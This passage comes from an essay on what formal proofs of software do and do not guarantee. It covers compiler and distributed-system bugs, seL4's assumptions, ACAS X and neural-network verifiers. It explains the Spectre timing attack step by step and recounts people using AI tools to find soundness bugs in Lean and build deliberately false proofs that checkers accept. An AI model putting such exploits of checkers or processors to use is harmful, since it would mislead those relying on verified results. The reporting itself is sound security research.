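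Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. In GCC, a widely used free compiler, 49 of the 79 bugs they reported were in the middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster. They found none in CompCert's middle stages, which its proof covered.

One of CompCert's faults affected this expression:

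```
-1 <= (1 && x)
```

The part in brackets is 1 if x is nonzero and 0 otherwise. Since −1 is smaller than both, the comparison is always true and should give 1. CompCert's code gave 0, the result of treating −1 as the unsigned number 4,294,967,295. This fault and five like it were in the front end, the compiler's first stage, which nobody had verified. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to cover more of that stage.

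Two other bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction has a 16-bit field for a distance in memory, so the distance must lie between −32,768 and 32,767. CompCert produced an instruction with −44,432 in that field, and its proof allowed this because the description omitted the limit. This is a case of McCarthy's second problem, with the formal description in place of the manual. The assembler rejected the number, so the error did no harm.

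Yang and colleagues then spent about six years of processor time testing the version of CompCert under development in early 2011. It was the only compiler they tested in which they found no wrong code. Csmith's programs contained no strings, floating-point numbers or recursion, so the tests could not reveal mistakes in handling those. Regehr, one of the four researchers, later wrote that confidence in CompCert also depends on whether its formal descriptions of C and the x86 processor are right. Richard Lipton had declared in 1979 that verification was bound to fail, but his blog quoted the CompCert result in *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019).

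### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several computers so it can survive losing one. The computers follow a protocol, a set of rules for agreeing on what happened and in what order. These protocols are notoriously hard to implement. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. They read the code, compared the systems with each other and deliberately disrupted the network and the disks. They found 16 bugs in more than eight months.

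| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool for IronFleet reported success after the theorem prover had crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out a repeated request twice |
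| Protocols | 0 | |

Most of these bugs involved ordinary events. Chapar's servers depended on a reliable network, but they sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. If an old update arrived a second time, a server could apply it again and overwrite newer data.

IronFleet's specification omitted a property that the program had. The servers recognised repeated requests and ignored the copies, so that a repeated request to add £100 to an account would add it only once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers confirmed that the specification didn't require the feature, but they disagreed that this was a bug, because their definition of correct behaviour didn't include it, and they added a comment to the code to make this clear.

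One of Verdi's bugs is harder to classify. The server crashed when another computer came back from a failure more than 500,000 requests behind. The crash occurred in a function that a tool had generated from verified code. The function did what its proof required, but each step used a little more memory, and the proof did not cover how much memory was available. Fonseca and colleagues attributed the crash to the system that ran the function, not to the verified protocol.

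Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports for four unverified distributed systems in real use. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, and every system had at least one protocol bug. They warned against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems were large products with many users and the verified ones were prototypes. It is still impressive that they found no protocol bugs in the verified systems after looking specifically for them for eight months. They attributed this to redundancy. One mistake by a programmer is enough to cause a bug in unverified code, but in a verified part the mistake can survive only if the specification or the verifier also has a fault that happens to hide it.

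### seL4 and the channels its proof does not cover

The kernel of an operating system controls the computer's memory and keeps other programs apart. *seL4*, published in *Communications*, the magazine that had printed Fetzer's article, describes a proof about a kernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language. The proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the code that starts the kernel were all correct. The developers have since removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors, where an automatic tool checks its output against the C code.

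seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains. On ARM processors it includes about 340 lines of assembly code, and the proof also leaves out about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. Some devices, such as network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor. The proof assumes that they are absent or do not misbehave, since one of them could overwrite the kernel. Anyone who connects such a device must therefore verify its driver, the program that controls it, for the proof to apply.

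The proof relies on a list of conditions under which the kernel can safely use virtual memory, the mechanism that gives each program its own view of the computer's memory. The developers proved that the kernel meets these conditions but not that the list is complete, and they acknowledge on the page that users "have to trust us". Smith had the same worry about models in general. Gerwin Klein's team still tests the verified code, he told Paulson.

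One of seL4's theorems concerns confidentiality, meaning that one program cannot learn another's secrets. It assumes that the hardware model includes every way information could escape. The developers write, "We know this not to be the case." The theorem covers information stored in the kernel, but not information someone could infer by measuring how long operations take.

Spectre, a family of attacks that researchers disclosed in January 2018, works in that way. Suppose a program checks that a position is within a list before reading the item there. A modern processor may predict the result and carry on before the check finishes, then discard the work if the prediction was wrong.

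An attacker first gives the program many valid positions, so that the processor predicts the check will succeed. The attacker then gives a position beyond the end of the list, where a secret is stored. The processor reads the secret, uses it to choose a second place in memory and reads that too, before the check fails and the processor discards both values. But the contents of the second place remain in the cache, a small, fast memory. The attacker times reads from several places to find which one is now faster to read, and this reveals the secret.

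At the end of this process, every value the program can read matches its specification. The processor has also followed its manual, which describes the results of instructions but not their effects on timing, so Tušil's defence of Hoare, that a processor which departs from its manual is broken, does not apply. Spectre does not quite fit McCarthy's second item either, because the manual was incomplete rather than incorrect. It is more like the moonrise at Thule, which was also missing from the model. seL4's theorems remain valid, including the one about confidentiality, but a user who concludes from that theorem that no secret can leak is mistaken.

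### Fifty-one instructions out of sixty-two

A zero-knowledge virtual machine runs a program and produces a short cryptographic certificate that the run was correct, so others can check the result without repeating the work. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had verified the core of one such machine, SP1 Hypercube, in Lean. They had compared 62 instructions with the official description of RISC-V, a public standard for processors. Gunton found complete and correct proofs for only 51 of the 62 (*On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, 2026).

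The standard tests for RISC-V exposed the one fault that affected running programs. An instruction called JALR adds two numbers, sets the last binary digit of the sum to 0, and continues the program at the resulting address. SP1 skipped the second step. If the sum is 1001, the program should continue at 1000, but SP1 kept 1001, failed a check that the address was a multiple of 4, and crashed. The theorem about JALR assumed that the sum was a multiple of 4, so it did not apply to this case.

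The fault could make SP1 refuse a valid program, which the proofs were never meant to rule out, but it could not make SP1 certify a false result. Succinct corrected the fault in the next release.

Alex Hicks then used a language model to audit the other theorems by listing what each one assumed and concluded and checking whether this was reasonable given the RISC-V standard. For an instruction that compares two numbers, a copying mistake had produced a theorem that assumed the same table entry was both 0 and 1. No entry can be both, so the theorem was true and Lean's checker was right to accept it, but it proved nothing about the instruction. The instruction worked correctly, and the proof was easy to repair.

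Six theorems about loading data from memory had unfinished steps. Four of them also wrongly compared instructions that load two or four bytes with the standard's rule for loading a single byte. Three more instructions had no theorem.

Nethermind handled the 41 arithmetic and logical instructions, and 40 of its proofs were sound. Succinct handled the other 21 itself, and only 11 of those had sound proofs. Ten of the 11 instructions without sound proofs were therefore in the part that Succinct had announced without finishing, and reading the theorems was enough to reveal the problem. Gunton recommended that an AI system and a person who had not worked on the proofs both review them before anyone makes public claims.

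### AI tools that search verified software

AI tools have made it much easier to look for security faults, and people have tried them on verified programs. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a data-compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. This theorem alone would also hold for two functions that left the data unchanged, but the library's proofs cover the compression method too.

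The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that the searching agent, a version of Claude, would not know the code was verified. The agent ran the library about 105 million times on altered inputs. It found no memory faults in the verified code and called the library one of the most memory-safe it had analysed.

It did find two bugs elsewhere. The first was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which no theorems covered. A misleading file could make it request more memory than the computer had, and crash. The second was in Lean's runtime system, the ordinary C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. When the runtime calculated how much memory to reserve, the result could exceed the largest number the machine could store and wrap round to a small one, so the program reserved far too little.

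People sometimes disagree about which parts of a product are verified. In February 2026 the security firm Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in CE Labs' cryptographic libraries, and followed them with *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026). CE Labs replied that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". A customer who buys a verified library may not know that "the verified code" can mean only part of it.

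### Faults in proof checkers

McCarthy's fourth problem is potentially the most serious, because a faulty checker casts doubt on every proof it has accepted. He suggested putting a great deal of work into verifying any widely used checker, and also having it check a proof of its own correctness. He admitted that this self-check is not conclusive in principle, but thought a bug was unlikely to be exactly the kind that would make the checker wrongly approve itself.

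Paulson, who developed the prover that the seL4 team uses, was similarly relaxed about soundness bugs, which let a checker accept a proof of something false. In a mailing-list exchange with Matthias Schmalz and others, he wrote that he had never seen any work "spoilt by soundness bugs in a theorem prover", but had seen a lot spoilt by unrealistic models and incorrect axioms.

These are good reasons not to worry about accidents, but they are weaker against someone trying to deceive a checker. Such a person needs only one rare case, and in 2026 AI tools became good at finding such cases. The July release notes of Lean (2026) report a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A false proof that used the bug would not have passed comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest.

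On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. (The conjecture states that, starting from any positive whole number, repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd numbers and adding 1, always leads to 1.) Lean accepted the disproof because of a fault in its kernel, the small program that checks each step of a proof. The developers say they had a correction ready an hour after someone reported the fault, in an account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

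An independently written second checker is an obvious defence, and one called nanoda did not have the fault that Kumar had used. But according to Lean's notes on the correction, a single false proof could exploit both that fault and a different one in nanoda. Kumar demonstrated this with a bug that nanoda's developers had only just fixed.

Lean's release of 21 August corrected several more kernel faults. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found one of them with the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent used it to produce two false proofs. Nanoda, a second checker, rejected both but accepted a false proof based on another of the faults. Lean's developers believe a third checker would have rejected that proof. Unlike the compilers that Yang and colleagues tested, Lean's kernel and Nanoda have shared a wrong answer, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a proof is correct than it seems.

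Some false proofs can be detected by checking which axioms they use. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a few-line proof of the theorem that Lean marked as correct. Lean can calculate a result by the rules of its logic or, more quickly, by running compiled code. For one extreme request to cut a piece out of a text, the logic gave an empty text and the compiled code gave the whole text. Together these results imply that an empty text is not empty, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The kernel was not at fault. A user who checked which axioms the theorem depended on would have seen an extra one, which states that the compiled code can be trusted.

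The same precaution would not have exposed a fault in Rocq (formerly Coq), the prover behind Verdi and Chapar. Rocq (2025) had already corrected one error that allowed contradictions. In August 2026, *CVE-2026-72714*, an entry in OSV's public record of security flaws, described another that had not yet been corrected. Rocq's own report would list no extra assumptions for a proof that exploited it.

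People made all these 2026 false proofs deliberately, and someone writing an honest proof is unlikely to produce one by accident. A disproof of a famous conjecture also attracts immediate suspicion, while a false proof that a payroll program is correct would attract much less. The danger is therefore greatest when nobody has a reason to doubt the conclusion and the source of the proof gains from its acceptance.

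### How many faults were inside the proofs

The tests of CompCert, the three distributed systems, SP1 and lean-zip uncovered 27 faults whose location the testers describe. (A few crashes of CompCert are not among them.)

| Source of the fault | Number |
|---|---|
| The machine itself | 0 |
| The formal description of the machine | 2 |
| The system that runs the compiled program | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
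| The specification | 2 |
| An assumption in a theorem that excluded valid cases | 1 |
| Unverified code connected to the verified code | 17 |

None of the 27 cases involved a program violating a theorem whose assumptions were true. Paulson had already drawn the same conclusion from seL4 and CompCert, writing that people do not seem to discover bugs in verified code. This is partly a matter of logic, because a program can violate a theorem about it only if an assumption was false or the proof was invalid. A fault can therefore lie inside the proved part only if a checker accepted an invalid proof. The comparison with unverified software is better evidence that proofs help. All the other compilers had bugs in their middle stages, and all four unverified distributed systems had bugs in their protocols.

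The largest group, 17 of the 27, is missing from McCarthy's list. He was thinking of a fully verified program, whereas the developers of these systems verified only the most difficult part. IronFleet had the least unverified code of the three distributed systems, and Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in its connecting code.

The count of zero hardware failures doesn't refute Fetzer, because nobody was looking for them. Fonseca and colleagues excluded them, and testers usually report a bug only if they can reproduce it. Most of the 27 faults are also unlike Smith's moon, which the designers had not thought of. Network programmers know that messages can arrive twice, and the testing tool that Fonseca and colleagues built tries such cases automatically and detected 13 of their 16 bugs.

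## Extending proofs to the world by modelling the environment

Smith objected in 1985 that a proof of correctness applies only to a model of the world. The most constructive reply is to put the relevant parts of the world into the proof, as explicit premises about things like radar, pilots and runways. If those premises are true, people can then prove that planes will land safely, not just that a program sends the right messages. John McCarthy sketched this approach in 1989, and the British software engineer Michael Jackson gave it a standard form in the 1990s.

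### McCarthy's control tower

In his September 1989 memo, McCarthy borrowed the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between illocutionary acts, which depend on what the speaker says, and perlocutionary acts, which depend on the effect of the words. Ordering someone to shut a door is an illocutionary act, while getting the person to shut it is a perlocutionary one.

McCarthy divided specifications in the same way, using a program that controls airport landings as his example. The program can detect whether a pilot has requested to land or acknowledged an instruction, whether a plane has landed and cleared the runway, and whether a plane is too close to the one ahead. It can clear a pilot to land, or tell a pilot to slow down or follow another plane.

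The illocutionary specification relates the program's inputs, outputs and internal record of the situation. It might forbid the program to clear a second plane before receiving a report that the first has left the runway. People can determine from the program's text and the definition of its language whether it complies. The perlocutionary specification is that the planes land safely, which also depends on accurate sensors, working radios, obedient pilots, sound aircraft and the absence of planes not using the system.

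McCarthy wrote that the second question can be mathematical only if somebody has a mathematical theory of how pilots and planes behave. With such a theory, verification is "just another branch of applied mathematics". Barwise reached a similar view the same month. McCarthy also proposed writing both specifications for one program and using the theory to prove that a program that meets the first will also meet the second.

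The false alarm at Thule illustrates his distinction. The warning system could have met an illocutionary specification to report every echo of a certain kind and still have failed at the perlocutionary task of warning only about missiles.

### Jackson's W, S and R

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separated three descriptions:

- R, the requirement, is what people want to be true of the world.
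- S, the specification, describes how the machine should behave where it meets the world.
- W, the domain assumptions, describes what is true of the machine's surroundings whatever the machine does.

(Jackson's article calls the assumptions E, for environment. Proposals for provably safe AI call their version of W a world model.) The aim is to show that

W, S ⊢ R

which means that R can be deduced from W and S together. Jackson insisted on a deduction. If "W and S imply R" merely happened to be true, it would be one more fact about the world and would belong in W.

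His example of a lift shows how such a deduction works. A sensor switches on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below a floor. A car whose motor has just stopped rises another 8 inches. If S requires the machine to stop the motor when the sensor switches on, the car will halt 0.25 inches below the floor. But if worn brakes let the car rise 12 inches instead, it will halt 3.75 inches above the floor, even though the machine has done what S requires.

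McCarthy's airport can take the same form. To keep the proof short, R here covers only one part of landing safely.

| | Statement |
|---|---|
| R | Two planes are never on the runway at once. |
| S | After clearing a plane to land, the program issues no other clearance until it receives a report that this plane has landed and left the runway. |
| W1 | The sensors report that a plane has left the runway only if it has. |
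| W2 | A plane goes onto the runway only after the program has cleared it, and only once for each clearance. |

For any two landings, the program cleared one plane before the other. By S, it cleared the second plane only after a report that the first had left the runway, and by W1 that report was true. By W2, the second plane went onto the runway only after it was cleared, when the first had already left. So the two planes were never on the runway at the same time.

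Now suppose that a pilot with no radio lands a light aircraft while an airliner is still rolling down the runway. W2 is then false, and two planes are on the runway even though the program has followed S throughout. The proof is still valid, because it shows only what follows if W1 and W2 are true.

In 2000 Jackson and Pamela Zave, with Carl and Elsa Gunter, published a fuller version that adds the program, P, and the machine that runs it, M. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach this version to software students. The program and the machine together have to guarantee the specification, so there are two deductions:

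M, P ⊢ S and W, S ⊢ R

Hoare's division proof is of the first kind, and his axioms of arithmetic are part of M. Fetzer doubted that anyone could be certain M was true of a physical computer. Smith doubted that W would include everything that mattered and that R would express what people wanted.

### An impossible overflow

In June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up because its engineers had relied on a false domain assumption. Easterbrook (2005) traces the accident to navigation software reused from Ariane 4. One of the software's calculations would overflow if it produced a number too large for the space reserved for it. An analysis for Ariane 4 had found that this was physically impossible, so the programmers left out the code to handle it, which kept the processor's workload below 80%. The number overflowed on Ariane 5 because that rocket gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane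 4.

The designers had also wrongly assumed that any fault would be a random hardware error, so they had the navigation unit shut down on a fault and leave the work to a backup. The backup was running the same software and had already failed in the same way. The main computer then interpreted a diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. By Easterbrook's timeline, the rocket began to disintegrate 33 seconds after launch.

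The engineers had not written a formal proof. A proof that assumed Ariane 4's limit on horizontal speed would have been valid, but it would not have applied to Ariane 5. It would still have listed the limit among its premises, where someone reusing the software could have looked for it.

### Which assumptions a proof exposes

Smith saw no reason to think that a formal proof would have led anyone at Thule to notice the moon, but Jackson's scheme suggests one. To prove that the station would report an attack only if missiles were coming, someone would have needed a premise such as "only missiles return echoes like these". Although that premise doesn't mention the moon, an engineer who had to confirm it would have had a reason to ask what else returns an echo.

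A premise can therefore rule out things that nobody has listed. If R required that a landing plane never meet anything on the runway, the proof above would fail, because W2 covers only planes. Someone could repair it by assuming that nothing goes onto the runway without clearance, which would exclude deer, fire engines and drones.

But this works only if the formal language can express the missing thing. If a model of the sky contains only missiles, aircraft and meteors, a proof will need no premise about the moon, because the people who chose the vocabulary have already left it out. Jackson recognised this difficulty, writing that any general statement about the environment may have an unlimited number of exceptions. He advised developers to choose a few basic terms and write down, in ordinary language, how to recognise what each one refers to.

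*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) applies this advice to a zoo turnstile. One requirement is that entries never exceed payments. The machine cannot detect an entry, but it can detect a coin and a push on the barrier, and it can lock the barrier. This is enough because of two facts about the turnstile: every entry follows a push, and nobody can push a locked barrier. So entries never exceed pushes, and the machine only has to lock the barrier in time to keep pushes from exceeding coins.

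Developers also need to describe the visitors. *Notes on Properties Needed in Software Safety Requirements* (Ladkin and Sieker, 2014) reprints a later version of the example in which entry costs two coins. A teacher with twenty children may insert forty coins as fast as possible while the children stream past. A developer who assumed that each visitor inserts two coins and then walks through would miss this case. Jackson wanted the visitors in the diagram of the problem so that developers would have to think about what visitors do.

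Jackson also proposed a rule for when to stop asking about a system's purpose. A developer can ask why a zoo charges for entry, then why its owners want money, and continue until the questions have little to do with the software. Jackson set the limit by the customer's authority and responsibilities. The customer here is the manager of admissions, who has no power over the lions' cages. This is a sensible limit on a developer's job, but it doesn't help with Smith's chain of intentions from world peace to a two-volt signal.

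Designers can also replace some assumptions with checks. McCarthy's program checks whether a pilot has acknowledged an instruction, so its designers don't have to assume that every message arrives. They still have to assume something about the world, namely that no acknowledgement is false, but this assumption is weaker and easier to defend.

### A bound on the chance of failure

The same division helps in estimating risk. Let F be the event that the requirement fails. Then

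P(F) ≤ P(W is false) + P(F, if W is true)

This is because every failure happens either when W is false or when W is true. The probability that W is false and a failure occurs is at most the probability that W is false, and the probability that W is true and a failure occurs is at most the probability of failure given that W is true.

Suppose there is a 0.01 chance that some assumption is false, and a 0.000000001 chance of failure if they are all true. The overall chance of failure is then at most 0.010000001. A perfect proof and perfect hardware would eliminate the second risk but lower this bound by only one part in ten million, while halving the chance of a false assumption would almost halve it.

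This is an upper limit, since a false assumption does not always cause an accident. If it does so one time in ten, the first term falls to 0.001, which is still a million times the second.

The 0.01 can also mean different things. It may mean that planes without radios turn up on one day in a hundred, in which case the airport will soon find out. Or it may mean there is a one in a hundred chance that the engineers have misunderstood their radar. In that case, years of operation without incident may not reveal the mistake, because the conditions that expose it have not yet occurred.

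### Littlewood and Rushby's possibly perfect program

Aviation regulators want the probability of a catastrophic failure to be about one in a billion per flight hour, or lower. Testing a single system for a billion hours would take about 114,000 years. A proof might provide the confidence that testing can't, but it doesn't give a failure rate.

Bev Littlewood, a statistician at City University London, and John Rushby, the computer scientist who had handled dependable computing for *Communications*, proposed a way round this in 2012. They asked how likely it is that a program is perfect, meaning it will never fail in its intended use. If an assessor judges from a proof and other evidence that there is a one in a thousand chance that the program is imperfect, then its chance of failing on any particular occasion is at most one in a thousand.

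That is not very impressive by itself, but it becomes more useful when there is a second system. Imagine a nuclear reactor with two safety systems, either of which can shut it down. System A is complicated and fails once in 10,000 emergencies. System B is small and verified, with a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. The reactor is in danger only if A fails and B is imperfect, and Littlewood and Rushby showed that the assessor may multiply the two numbers:

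1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

Engineers cannot usually multiply the failure rates of two programs in this way. In the 1980s John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately, and found that they failed on the same inputs more often than expected by chance. Cases that are hard for one programmer tend to be hard for another. But whether B is perfect does not change from one emergency to the next. Once the assessor knows the two probabilities, learning that a particular emergency is hard for A gives no further evidence about whether B is perfect.

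In practice nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, and one mistake may make both estimates wrong. For instance, both systems may rely on the same false assumption about how the reactor heats up. Littlewood and Rushby therefore had the assessor add a third number to the product, to cover doubts that affect both systems. If that number is 1 in 100,000, the bound rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 99,000, and shared assumptions again account for almost all of it.

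Their mathematics is sound, but the inputs vary in quality. About 30,000 realistic trials without a failure would support the figure for A with 95% confidence. No comparable experiment exists for B, so its figure is an expert's judgement. Fonseca and colleagues found at least one bug in each of the three verified distributed systems they studied, so a one in 1,000 chance of imperfection would have been far too optimistic for those systems as a whole. The figure is easier to believe for a small component with little unverified code around it.

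### Where dangerous software errors come from

Most of the evidence suggests that accidents come from faulty requirements and assumptions. The second term of the bound would deserve more attention if most accidents came from programs that violated their specifications.

Robyn Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied errors that engineers found while testing the software of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. In Voyager, 87 errors had potential effects serious enough to count as safety-related, as did 122 in Galileo. In about half of these (52% for Voyager, 47% for Galileo), a function was present but did not behave as required.

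When Lutz traced the errors back to human mistakes, the main cause was that people had failed to recognise or understand the requirements. Nearly half of the safety-related errors of that kind involved missing requirements. A proof can reveal that a programmer misread a written requirement, but it cannot check a program against a requirement that nobody wrote. Errors in how the software interacted with other parts of the spacecraft came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams. Some programmers had no documents describing how the hardware behaved.

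Lutz counted errors found in late testing, not accidents. Earlier tests had probably removed many simple coding mistakes, so requirements errors would make up a larger share of that count than of the errors in the software as first written. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski later looked at seven spacecraft after launch. When problems in flight led engineers to change the requirements, the existing ones had rarely been wrong. The engineers usually added new ones to handle rare events or make up for failing hardware.

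Real incidents provide some evidence too. Britain's Health and Safety Executive examined 34 incidents involving control systems and named inadequate specification as the primary cause of 15 (44%), according to the tutorial *Engineering Safety-Related Requirements for Software-Intensive Systems*.

Leveson had signed the angriest letter against Fetzer in 1989. In her 2020 column, she made a much stronger claim, blaming unsafe requirements for "virtually all" accidents involving software. Daylight notes that she also preferred to keep a human in the control loop.

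"Virtually all" is hard to establish. Jackson attributes the Therac-25 radiation accidents to fairly straightforward programming errors. In a paper on spacecraft accidents, Leveson herself complained that investigators had implicated the software in several official reports without examining how it was developed. Coding errors may therefore have gone unnoticed. Still, Lutz's study and the British figures support the weaker claim that requirements are the largest single source of danger.

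Formal methods can still help with requirements. Lutz recommended using formal specifications alongside ordinary language. Ladkin and Sieker describe an aircraft flight guidance system whose designers expected their written requirements to be complete, unambiguous and consistent. When researchers translated the requirements into logic and checked them against a formal model, nearly all the requirements needed changes. Leveson worries that formal notation makes requirements harder for experts in other fields to review. The company Praxis partly remedied this by spending a few days teaching such experts to read the notation.

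### ACAS X and the pilot who obeys

Airliners carry a system called TCAS II, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another plane comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed a successor, ACAS X, which looks up its advice in large tables computed in advance. In work published from 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues proved when such advice is safe. They defined danger as two planes coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

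Their basic theorem covers the continuous motion of both planes, and so it concerns the world in a way that Hoare's division proof does not. It assumes that:

- both planes fly straight at constant horizontal speed;
- the other plane does not change its rate of climb or descent;
- the pilot begins to follow the advice within a fixed delay;
- the pilot then accelerates up or down at no less than a quarter of the acceleration of gravity until the plane reaches the advised rate.

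Two planes are flying level at the same height, straight towards each other, when ACAS X advises one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. If the pilot reacts after five seconds, the plane reaches that rate 3.1 seconds later, having gained 39 feet. It takes another 2.4 seconds to gain the 61 feet that bring the vertical separation to 100 feet. The advice therefore has to come at least 10.6 seconds before the planes are within 500 feet of each other. If it comes 15 seconds before, the climbing plane will be about 211 feet higher by then. But if the other pilot starts an identical climb at the same moment, the planes will still be at the same height.

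Jeannin and his colleagues compared their theorem with the advice given by a development version of ACAS X and found cases where the two conflicted. Real pilots do not always fly as the proof assumes, but it was still useful to the designers, because advice that fails even under such favourable assumptions needs to be re-examined.

TCAS II had also undergone a formal check, in which Mats Heimdahl and Leveson examined its requirements for consistency and completeness. Ladkin and Sieker point out that completeness in such a check is always relative to chosen criteria. Ladkin later found that TCAS II had properties that could contribute to a collision, and he and Sieker give the case as an example of two requirements whose combination people had not properly understood.

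On 1 July 2002 two planes fitted with TCAS II were approaching each other over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The system told one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller, who did not know this, told the first crew to descend. McCarthy had listed the obedience of pilots among his assumptions, but this crew obeyed the controller instead of the system. Both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

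## Proofs about neural networks and the machines that run them

Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to give the advice in ACAS Xu, a version of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X, and these networks have become a standard test for methods of proving things about learned programs. A neural network multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to each sum, and repeats this over several layers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, adjusts the weights until the network does well on a set of examples. The trained network is still a program that runs on a machine, so Fetzer's and Smith's objections both apply to proofs about it.

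### What a verifier proves

Most of these proofs concern networks that classify images. The network gives each class a score and labels the image with the highest-scoring class. Changes too small for a person to notice can make it pick a different label, and a verifier tries to prove that no small change to a particular image will do so. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) define this property in *No Soundness in the Real World*: every image within a distance ε of the original must get the same label. Under one common measure of distance, every pixel may change by up to ε at once.

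Testing cannot establish this, because a 28-by-28-pixel image has about 10³⁷⁴ variants if each pixel may stay the same or become one step lighter or darker.

A network with one input and two hidden units shows how a proof can cover them all. Let x be the brightness of a single pixel, from 0 to 1:

h₁ = ReLU(2x)

h₂ = ReLU(2x − 1)

m = h₁ − h₂ − 0.7

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The margin m is the score for "light" minus the score for "dark", so the label is "light" whenever m is positive. At x = 0.5, the units give h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, and m is 0.3. With ε = 0.1, the verifier has to show that m is positive for every x from 0.4 to 0.6.

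The simplest method passes the whole interval through the network. Since 2x lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so does h₁. 2x − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.2. The margin is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.1, which is too low to prove the property. But the margin never actually gets that low, because h₁ is 0.8 only at x = 0.4 and h₂ is 0.2 only at x = 0.6.

One remedy is to split the interval in half:

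- For x from 0.4 to 0.5, h₁ is at least 0.8 and h₂ is 0, so m is at least 0.1.
- For x from 0.5 to 0.6, h₁ is at least 1 and h₂ is at most 0.2, so m is again at least 0.1.

This proves the property. Another remedy is to keep track of how h₂ depends on x. For x between 0.4 and 0.6, h₂ is at most x − 0.4. So m is at least 2x − (x − 0.4) − 0.7 = x − 0.3, which is at least 0.1, and no split is needed.

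With ε = 0.2 the property is false, since x = 0.3 gives m = −0.1. A good verifier will find this counterexample.

A quicker method works if someone knows how sensitive the network is. In the example, m never changes by more than twice the change in x, so a change of 0.1 can lower m by at most 0.2, from 0.3 to 0.1. The 2 is called a Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes networks whose designers control this constant layer by layer, so that checking an image takes little more work than classifying it.

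### From two units to 138 million parameters

Splitting on a unit that may be on or off doubles the number of cases, so splitting on thirty such units gives more than a billion. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites a 2017 proof that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Verifiers for large networks therefore often stop without an answer.

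They still solve many problems in practice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how thirteen tools did on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with splitting, solved 3,164 problems, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and similar numbers). α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the properties set for it, which allowed changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image.

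The tools announce a result without giving a proof of the kind that Lean checks, and the organisers count "the property holds" as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. Eight of the thirteen tools had at least one answer marked wrong. α,β-CROWN was penalised only on a set of problems that its own team had designed with hidden counterexamples. On 200 problems about small vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported 200 proofs, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, or a bug. Nobody could tell which from the competition, because the people who set the problems had removed most of those with counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, which would help a lot with McCarthy's worry about faulty checkers.

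Networks designed for certification can be larger. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports certified image classifiers with billions of parameters, but the method depends on special layers that control the Lipschitz constant, so it does not work on ordinary networks.

Proving things about language models is much harder. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives proved bounds for GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, but only for individual attention layers, not for the text the model writes. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains why a verifier that can only try inputs cannot feasibly prove a claim about all texts up to a given length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten pieces, and in the worst case the verifier would have to try them all. A proof needs a set of texts with enough structure for someone to reason about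 them together.

### When the machine rounds

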